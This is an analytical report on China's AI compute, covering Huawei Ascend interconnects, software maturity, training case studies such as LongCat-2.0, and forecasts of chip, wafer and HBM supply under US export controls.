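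Training runs are interrupted more often as clusters grow. If each chip stops the run once every five years on average, a run on 10,000 chips would stop five or six times a day, and a run on 50,000 chips would stop about 27 times a day. A developer who makes up for weak chips by using more of them will therefore spend more time recovering from failures.

### Why the links between chips matter

No single chip can hold a model with a trillion parameters, so developers divide the work, usually in several ways at once:

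- **Data parallelism:** groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it on different text. After each step, they combine their corrections.
- **Tensor parallelism:** several chips share each large multiplication and exchange partial results in every layer of the model.
- **Pipeline parallelism:** different chips hold successive layers and pass results along. Some chips sit idle while they wait for work to arrive.
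- **Expert parallelism:** this suits mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, so the tokens have to travel between chips.

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links because the chips exchange data so often. Chips with little memory need more tensor parallelism, since each can hold only a small piece of the model.

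In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute measured how much time this traffic took when they trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro further on Huawei's Ascend 910C. At first, communication took 52% of the processors' time. Tensor and data parallelism caused nearly half of the communication, and pipeline parallelism caused more than a third. Expert parallelism caused only 14.5% because of the system's fast links.

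The engineers then divided the model differently, overlapped communication with calculation and rewrote the slowest code. These changes raised utilization from 11.67% to 34.22%, so the same chips did almost three times as much work, a bigger improvement than a new generation of chips usually brings.

### Huawei's very large scale-up domains

Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips by joining more of them with its fastest links. Epoch AI compares these groups of chips, called scale-up domains, with Nvidia's. Bandwidth here means how much data each chip can send per second in one direction.

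| System | Chips in the domain | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | Late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | Late 2027 (planned) |
| Nvidia NVL72, Blackwell | 72 | 0.9 | Shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72, Rubin | 72 | 1.8 | Late 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576, Rubin Ultra | 576 | 1.8 | 2028 (planned) |

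Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 910C chips in 16 racks. On paper, it has about 1.9 times the 16-bit speed of an Nvidia rack with 72 B300s. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists a power rating of 700 watts for the 910C and 1,200 for the B300. At those ratings, the chips alone would draw about 270 kilowatts in Huawei's system and 86 in Nvidia's. After adjusting for speed, Huawei's chips would use about 1.7 times as much power for the same amount of computation. Huawei's optical links between racks widen the gap, because the copper links between Nvidia's 72 chips use less power.

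An Atlas 950 SuperPoD is about as fast at 8-bit computation as 1,800 B300s, or 25 Nvidia racks. If each Ascend 950 and its share of the server draw 1 kilowatt, the pod needs about 8 megawatts, compared with just over 3 megawatts for the B300s.

The pod's bandwidth of 1.0 terabyte per second isn't directly comparable to Blackwell's 0.9. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they are sending to. The CloudMatrix 384 can do this too, at its lower speed. Huawei can't build such a network for 8,192 chips, so the larger pod links them in a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full pod.

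A chip can send 1.0 terabyte per second into this network, but data for a distant chip has to cross links that many other chips share. Huawei doesn't publish how much data can pass between two halves of the pod at once, so outsiders can't tell how much slower distant traffic is.

Data also slows sharply when it leaves an Nvidia Blackwell rack, to 0.1 terabytes per second per chip, a ninth of the speed inside. Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic within the rack, which is often possible. Huawei trained its Pangu Ultra MoE model with tensor parallelism across 8 chips and expert parallelism across 4 such groups. The most demanding exchanges therefore involved only 32 chips, which would fit in one Nvidia rack.

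A much larger domain helps most when a developer spreads a model's experts over hundreds of chips. Each chip then holds fewer experts, and the system has more total memory. Huawei says nearly all the messages sent here are tiny, so the bandwidth of each link matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive them. For other work, the benefit may not justify the extra switches and optical parts, which use power and break down. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip racks, but it plans to link 576 chips in 2028, so it evidently expects some benefit from larger domains.

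### What CUDA has that CANN lacks

AI developers usually write in a framework such as PyTorch rather than programming the chip directly. For each operation, the framework calls a small program known as a kernel. CUDA supplies these kernels for Nvidia's chips, and CANN supplies them for Huawei's. As *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains, CANN also includes HCCL, a communication library that moves data between chips. If a kernel is missing, slow or inaccurate, the developer has to fix it or wait for Huawei to do so.

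Nvidia introduced CUDA more than a decade before Huawei introduced CANN, and many developers have since tested CUDA, documented it and built other tools on it. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe CANN as poorly documented and prone to crashes, with little support from other companies' software.

The measurements in *SLAI T-Rex* show which operations CANN's immaturity slows. Ordinary matrix multiplication ran well, keeping the chip's matrix unit busy roughly 85% to 95% of the time. Sparse attention, DeepSeek's method of making a model look at only part of a long text, ran poorly. One kernel for it took 17% of the computing time, but the chip's arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that time, and the chip spent most of the rest moving data. CANN therefore seems good at operations that every model uses but much weaker at new ones, which frontier developers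 are likely to invent.

Meituan had similar problems. Its engineers wrote their own kernels for attention and for routing tokens to experts, and rewrote basic ones to make them more accurate, according to 凤凰网's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026). The article notes that developers can usually get such kernels ready-made for Nvidia's chips. AI coding tools add to Nvidia's advantage because they were trained on a great deal of public CUDA code and much less code for Ascend. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent to tune its Ascend kernels.

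CANN could improve as Chinese developers use it. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies used it heavily and reported what broke. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, since a shortage of Nvidia chips gives them a reason to put up with CANN's faults. Chinese developers also publish more of their models' designs than American companies do, so Huawei can learn early what the next models will need.

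凤凰网 reports that more than a thousand engineers worked at the headquarters of iFlytek, a Chinese speech and AI company, at the peak of a joint project with Huawei that began in 2023. Few customers can expect that much help, and a kernel written for Meituan's model helps other developers only if Meituan shares it or Huawei builds a general version. Epoch AI says Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

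Developers can also adapt the model to the chip. Before training Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs to find one that suited its hardware. China Telecom's researchers redesigned a recent model around the 910C, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). Adapting the model can raise utilization considerably, but it rules out some designs that might have produced a better model.

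### Which models Chinese chips have trained

News reports often say that a model "runs on" or was "built for" Chinese chips without specifying the stage. Pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text, needs the most computing power. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and carry out particular tasks. Inference, which is the use of the trained model, is easier to move to a new chip because it doesn't need a weeks-long run across the whole cluster. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Huawei's goal as ensuring that its Ascend chips can run every AI model. Huawei could achieve that even if no leading developer used Ascend for pretraining.

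Until recently, Chinese developers pretrained almost all their models on American chips. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist found that only 2 models in a smaller set of 22 notable ones were trained on Chinese chips. The table lists the main cases in which developers or the press report training on Chinese chips.

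| Date | Model and developer | Parameters | Chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Spark 3.5, iFlytek | About 100 billion or more | Huawei Ascend | All training |
| May 2025 | Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascends | All training |
| January 2026 | RoboBrain 2.5, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 8 billion | About 1,000 from Moore Threads | All training |
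| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adapted by the Shenzhen team | 1.6 trillion | About 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Post-training |
| June 2026 | LongCat-2.0, Meituan | 1.6 trillion | About 50,000, reportedly Ascends | All training |
| By July 2026 | Ernie 5.1, Baidu | – | Baidu's own Kunlun chips | Training |
| November 2026 | Xing4.1-Preview, China Telecom | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | All training |

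In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried in 2025 to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The reported causes were unstable performance, slow links between chips, and problems with Huawei's software, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

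Huawei had published far more encouraging results in May 2025. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reported a utilization of 30.0% on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9% on about 4,000, while processing speed rose from 610,000 to 1.46 million tokens per second. These figures are consistent with each other, since 1.5 times as many chips at 1.6 times the utilization should give 2.4 times the speed. However, the absolute level of utilization depends on the peak speed that Huawei assumed.

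The two results are compatible. Huawei was training a model it had designed for its own chips, and the people who wrote CANN were available to help, whereas DeepSeek wanted to train the model it had planned. The Pangu cluster was also small. Huawei simulated the older 910B, which can do about 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 30% of that speed, 6,000 of them would do the work of about 750 B300s running at 40% of theirs. Huawei also had an obvious interest in presenting its chips well, and the claim that Pangu performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1 comes from Huawei itself.

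In April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek had trained V4, its next flagship model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek's technical report supports a narrower claim. According to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), the company had verified one method of expert parallelism on both Nvidia's and Huawei's processors. 凤凰网 cites media reports that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia's chips and adapted it to Ascend for inference. *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also says that DeepSeek used Chinese chips only for inference. This account is probably right, since the Chinese press later treated training on Ascend as a new step for the company.

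The Shenzhen team did train V4, but on a modest scale. It started with DeepSeek's finished model and made it better at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. One stage used only 10,000 examples. James is doubtful about how the project was first announced. When Feng (2026) reported on it in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, the general picture was still that Chinese chips did well at inference and struggled with training.

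Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026) reported on 17 June that nobody was known to have pretrained a top Chinese model on Chinese chips. Less than two weeks later, Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which was trained on Chinese chips. Shen's *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (2026) compares it with DeepSeek's latest flagship, which has the same number of parameters.

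Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the strongest evidence so far that frontier models can be trained on Chinese chips, partly because it comes from a customer and not from Huawei. According to the *LongCat-2.0* model card, Meituan pretrained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens without ever having to go back to an earlier version and repeat work. Meituan doesn't name the chip's manufacturer, but 凤凰网 says the cluster used Huawei's Ascend chips. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) supports this, reporting that Meituan described handling errors in HCCL, Huawei's communication library. The article also says that Meituan cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%.

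Meituan had been working on Chinese chips since 2023 and wanted a supply that Washington couldn't cut off. DeepSeek, according to 凤凰网, put the quality of its models first and didn't want to lose time. If so, Meituan's success doesn't mean that a developer in a hurry would also have chosen Chinese chips.

China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview suggests that Meituan's result wasn't a one-off. Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, calls it the largest model with public weights trained on an entirely Chinese system. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 also has public weights and is more than five times as large, so the description holds only if Meituan's software doesn't count as entirely Chinese. China Telecom used MindSpore, Huawei's replacement for PyTorch. The company is state-owned, so it is under more pressure than most to buy Chinese technology.

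There is much less evidence for other Chinese chips. Baidu has a cluster of 34,000 Kunlun chips and reportedly used Kunlun to train Ernie 5.1. Alibaba introduced a chip for both training and inference in May 2026, but the known reports about its newest models concern Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. A large internet company that buys Cambricon's chips told reporters it used them only for inference.

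Zhipu, another leading developer, has used Chinese chips for GLM-Image, an image generator. The public evidence on Moonshot is mainly the disputed documents about rented Nvidia servers. MiniMax works with Huawei on inference. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 in December 2026 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint.

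### How efficiently LongCat's chips worked

Meituan's figures are detailed enough to estimate how much computation each chip did. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion parameters per token on average, so training takes roughly 6 × 48 billion = 288 billion operations per token. Training on 35 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 1.0 × 10^25 operations, which is three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed but a tenth of a 10^26-operation run.

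Meituan says the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day when it was running steadily. Spread over 50,000 chips, this gives

288 × 10^9 × 10^12 ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 50,000 ≈ 67 trillion operations per second per chip

The chips ran at about 8% of their 16-bit peak if they were 910Cs, or about 17% if they were 910Bs or if Meituan counted each of the 910C's two dies as a chip. Both figures are minimums, because the calculation leaves out attention and Meituan gave only a lower limit for the speed. xyzlabs reports utilization of more than 30% in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*. That would require either a chip with a peak of only about 220 trillion operations per second, slower than a 910B, or a different way of counting.

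The LongCat run therefore looks more like a success for reliability than for efficiency. About 7,000 B300s would have done the same work in the same time at the 21% utilization measured in *Beam Model Technical Report*, and fewer than 4,000 at 40%.

### How many Ascend chips match 10,000 B300s

The same method gives the number of Ascend chips a developer would need to replace a cluster of 10,000 B300s:

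Ascend chips = 10,000 × (B300 speed ÷ Ascend speed) × (B300 utilization ÷ Ascend utilization)

The 16-bit speeds, in trillions of operations per second, are 2,250 for the B300, about 790 for the 910C and probably 500 for the 950DT. With the B300s at 40% and the 910Cs at 30%, the answer is

10,000 × (2,250 ÷ 790) × (40 ÷ 30) ≈ 38,000

| B300 utilization | Ascend utilization | 910Cs needed | 950DTs needed |
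|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 28,000 | 45,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 38,000 | 60,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 57,000 | 90,000 |
| 21% | 30% | 20,000 | 31,500 |

The last row compares an ordinary result on Nvidia's chips with one of the best on Huawei's, so it favors Huawei. The second row is probably a fairer comparison of two skilled teams, but nobody has publicly shown 30% on tens of thousands of Ascends. A developer would need about 135,000 chips running at the speed LongCat's achieved to match 10,000 B300s running at 40%.

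Those 10,000 B300s would finish a run of 10^26 operations in a little over four months. The 50,000 chips Meituan used for LongCat would take almost a year, which is too long for most frontier developers because their competitors release new models every few months. To train at this scale on Ascends, a Chinese developer would have to raise utilization a lot or use several times as many chips as Meituan did.

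DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes this to a 3 November 2026 report in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited several industry sources. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs planned for DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks at 30% utilization, or in six months at 8%. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan, and Huawei would first have to deliver the chips.

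## How many AI chips China can make

DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia would need 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types that year, which together would have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships in the same period.

To make an Ascend chip, Huawei needs logic dies, memory, and a factory that can join them in one package. SMIC makes the logic dies, and its output depends on its lithography machines and on how many dies are faulty. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the scarcest input, so it limits how many chips Huawei can finish.

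### Logic dies from SMIC

The controls on lithography machines limit how finely SMIC can print chips more than they limit how many wafers it can process. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) explains that ASML of the Netherlands could still sell China older machines such as the NXT:1980, even for some SMIC factories. These machines can make 7-nanometre-class chips, but Epoch doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond about the 5-nanometre level this decade.

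Chinese companies have also bought a lot of chipmaking equipment before new rules could stop them. Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis say that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls six months late or not at all. Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of machines. Huawei, which is building its own factories, spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

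Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The number of usable dies on each wafer depends on the yield, which falls exponentially as dies get larger.

A standard wafer fits about 80 of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies or about 140 of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. At the defect rate in Epoch's phone-chip example, 14 of the larger dies or about 50 of the smaller ones would work. Each packaged chip needs two dies. If a fifth of the packages then fail, as Epoch assumes for the 910C, SMIC gets fewer than six 910Cs or about 20 Ascend 950s from a wafer.

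At these rates, Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 would take about 130,000 wafers, or 11,000 a month. That is roughly a fifth of SMIC's advanced capacity, so SMIC should have enough left for Huawei's phones and for other chip designers. Patel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, expecting Ascend dies to need at most 20,000 wafers a month.

The conclusion depends on SMIC's defect rate, which it doesn't publish. With twice as many defects, the same chips would need about 48,000 wafers a month, nearly all of SMIC's advanced capacity. The 910C's large dies would use three quarters of those wafers. Selling partly faulty dies would reduce the number of wafers needed, but logic could still quickly become scarce if SMIC's yields are much worse than analysts assume. That risk gives Huawei another reason to prefer small dies.

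Packaging seems less of a constraint, because China has large, experienced packaging companies, such as JCET and Tongfu.

### The foreign parts behind Huawei's output

Until 2026 Huawei relied heavily on foreign-made parts. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. Epoch AI says that Huawei got around US export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through a shell company, Sophgo.

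Those dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly of the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. Those chips needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so some of the TSMC dies probably lasted into 2026. Patel and colleagues expected them to run out by about June.

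The arithmetic also lends some support to McGuire's suspicion that TSMC might have made nearly all of the 910B and 910C dies. If so, Huawei's past shipments are weak evidence of what SMIC can do, and 2026 is the first real test of Chinese production.

Huawei obtained its memory in much the same way, though most of the purchases were legal. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls of December 2024 took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

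After the deadline, two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly supplied China with more HBM, attached to chips that did not work. Patel and colleagues, who publicised the scheme, believed it had stopped by September 2025 because the distributors' revenues had returned to normal. Epoch AI uses the companies' unusually high monthly revenues and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte to estimate continuing smuggling, but calls the result highly speculative.

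To estimate how much memory remained at the start of 2026, Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Making 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight would have used 7.6 million, including those lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch adds another 150,000 910Cs because Huawei probably used smuggled memory for some of its 2025 chips, leaving more of the stockpile unused.

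The remainder depends heavily on these assumptions. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks, the rest would have been enough for only 150,000 chips, before counting the memory that smuggling saved. In either case, Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. Huawei can't easily save it for newer chips, because these older, slower stacks don't fit the 950DT.

### Huawei's output in 2026

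Epoch bases its 2026 estimate on the memory available for each type of chip. The H100-equivalents (H100e) in the table are calculated from 8-bit speeds for the 950s and 16-bit speeds for the 910C, which doesn't support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
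| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.80 | 344,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 884,000 |

Epoch rounds Huawei's total to 880,000 H100e. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100e, in the same year, so Huawei's output would be 3.8% of Nvidia's. The share would reach 6% if Huawei's output were at the top of Epoch's interval and Nvidia's at the bottom. Nvidia would ship about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each would have on average more than six times the computing power.

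Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 14% of Huawei's total. Chips with foreign memory provide 43%, and the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM, provides the other 43%. Huawei designed the 950PR for inference, not training. Without it, Huawei's output in 2026 would be about 505,000 H100e.

Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch cites. The match is limited confirmation because half of Epoch's total comes from another press report about Huawei's plans, which put the 950PR at 750,000 units. It suggests that Huawei could get enough memory to carry out its plan, but Huawei may still have fallen short.

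### Why other forecasts differ

| Forecast | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 | Computing power relative to Nvidia's output, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% to 5% |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000, with Chinese HBM only | – |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

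SemiAnalysis and Epoch make very different forecasts for 2026, but they give similar estimates of how many Ascends Huawei could build with Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis expected the memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch expects CXMT and its smaller rival XMC to supply enough for 240,000 950DTs. Most of the remaining difference comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory. SemiAnalysis considered such chips unsuitable for leading language models or large-scale inference, but Huawei has since planned to make the 950PR its best-selling product.

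In September 2025, SemiAnalysis published its figure of 805,000 chips for that year. McGuire wrote in December that 800,000 would be twice the highest public estimate for 2025. He credited SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, which looks more like its forecast for 2026. McGuire's high case for 2025 was closer to other analysts' central estimate than his median case was. He also cites the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Chinese AI chips for 2025, which now looks far too low.

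These corrections roughly double the estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 but don't change the comparison with Nvidia much. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei produces about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025. That falls to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia is increasing both the number and the speed of its chips.

The export controls on memory probably explain a large part of Huawei's shortfall. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the logic dies available. At 0.8 H100e each, that is 4 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's expected output. This is an upper limit, since it assumes that SMIC would give Ascend chips most of its advanced capacity. Patel and colleagues favour stricter controls, but the Chinese government also seems to think that memory is the bottleneck. In trade talks, it asked the US to relax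 the restrictions on HBM but reportedly did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### CXMT's memory

CXMT is trying to replace the foreign stacks. By August 2026 it had started making small quantities of HBM3E, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Nvidia uses this type of memory in the H200. Epoch puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the best, so making HBM3E in volume would narrow the gap to one generation until CXMT's foreign competitors advance again.

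CXMT is about to start larger-scale production of advanced AI memory, but with very poor yields. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people who said that as few as 20% of the chips were usable. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) gives a range of 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix, and reports that CXMT planned to start within two months of late October. At a 25% yield, CXMT would need almost three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of working chips.

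HBM is hard to make partly because one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack, so small improvements in each step have a large effect. If each layer in a stack of eight memory dies has an 82% chance of working, the whole stack works only about 20% of the time. Raising the chance to 96% per layer would increase that to about 70%. CXMT may therefore improve quickly once its engineers find the main causes of failure.

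The new memory will come too late for this year's Ascend chips. Epoch assumes it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip, so wafers that CXMT starts in December 2026 would supply chips from about May 2027. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* also reports that mass production is possible in 2027. Risk production is an early stage of production, before the manufacturer has fully proved the process.

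CXMT is unlikely to run out of wafers. Patel and colleagues expected its total capacity to reach 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, nearly all for ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch, forecasts that CXMT will use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. To convert production lines to HBM, CXMT needs machines that etch and fill the tiny vertical holes that carry signals through the stack of dies.

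The United States controls only some of this equipment. According to Epoch, the rules cover etching machines from the American company Lam Research but not those from its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List, which still had not happened in September 2025. Patel and colleagues think well-chosen restrictions could greatly slow the conversion, but warn that CXMT could hand some of the steps to other Chinese companies.

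### Output through 2030

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Epoch estimates that it could produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The corresponding share for 2026 is only about 0.5%. Epoch separates the gap into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 times as much memory × 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte ≈ 200

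2028: 11 times as much memory × 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte ≈ 100

Huawei's memory shortage should therefore ease a lot by 2028, but Nvidia's faster chips will offset much of the benefit. Huawei compares better with Nvidia on total memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference. On that measure, its output using Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

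The 1% forecast leaves out chips like the 950PR, although Huawei can probably make them entirely from Chinese parts. Adding the 950PR to the 950DTs with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100e in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei could make more chips like the 950PR in later years if HBM stays scarce, though its published plans don't include this.

The 2028 figure may also be too low because Epoch assumed that the Ascend 960 would still be Huawei's main chip that year, but Huawei now plans to release the 970 in 2028. The 970 has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), the same as the 960DT, but its target speed at 4 bits is 3.5 times as high. If it were twice as fast as the 960DT at 8 bits and Huawei made nothing else, the same supply of memory would support about 2 million H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei would then need more logic silicon for every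 gigabyte of memory, so SMIC could become the bottleneck again.

Smuggled memory could raise output much more, but only in implausible quantities. Epoch AI considers a case in which smugglers bring in ten times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028. Huawei would then produce about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion. At the same price per gigabyte, and allowing for packaging losses and other buyers, the smuggled HBM in Epoch's estimate for 2026 would cost about $180 million, so smugglers would have to expand the trade more than 200-fold.

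Epoch's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month, compared with one outside estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, equal to 12% to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

Even this would be less than the 23 million H100e that Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, leaving Huawei more than four years behind in quantity. The calculation is rough because it assumes a speed and memory size for a chip that Huawei has barely described. Only a very large error would hide a Huawei output equal to Nvidia's, but a smaller one could still mean that the supply of computing power inside China is twice the estimate.

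### Who sells AI chips in China

At the end of September 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though he admitted that Nvidia's sales there were hard to measure (ServerNews, citing The Register). His claim is plausible for legal sales, since Nvidia's licensed sales from late July to late October came to about 87,000 H100e, while Huawei's expected output for 2026 averages 220,000 per quarter.

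Huawei's lead is much less certain if smuggled chips are counted. Measured by 16-bit speed, the Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2025 total about 580,000 H100e, while Epoch estimates that the chips smuggled that year total 480,000. Nvidia's legal sales could also recover if it delivers the weaker graphics cards that Chinese internet companies have ordered.

Huawei's success in China is weak evidence that it could compete elsewhere, because its customers at home have few legal alternatives and the government encourages them to buy Chinese products. Xu acknowledged that Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet even Chinese demand. It supplies a few foreign customers but has no plans for a larger expansion abroad.

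*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports the research firm TrendForce's estimates of shares of China's AI server market.

| Supplier | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and other foreign companies | 34% | 21% |
| Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip suppliers | 46% | 56% |
| Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves | 20% | 23% |

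Chinese internet companies such as Alibaba and Baidu have their own chips, and their market share suggests that counting only Huawei misses a substantial part of Chinese production. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces, which would leave about 220,000 H100e for everyone else in 2026. TrendForce's figures imply that Huawei has at most 71% of the market for Chinese chips, even if it and the internet companies are the only suppliers. If that share also held for computing power, the other companies would add at least 360,000 H100e.

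Chinese companies together would then make about 1.1 to 1.2 million H100e in 2026, perhaps somewhat more, which is roughly 5% of Nvidia's output. The total can't grow much faster than the supply of HBM, because Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others need it too. Epoch expects these companies' share of CXMT's production to rise from 25% in 2026 to 35% in 2028. Their gains will mostly come at Huawei's expense.

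### New limits on foreign foundries

A Chinese designer could avoid SMIC's limits if a foreign foundry made its dies. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it harder to get such dies by describing them falsely. BIS presumes that a logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip, so the foundry or packaging company needs a licence to deliver it unless the company can overcome the presumption.

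The South Korean newspaper ETNews describes the three ways to do so in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026). The designer could be one that BIS had approved or authorised, the foundry could verify the chip, or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished chip had fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) adds that foundries have to investigate authorised designers and report on them.

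The November 2026 rule leaves only the first way for designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and to designers elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

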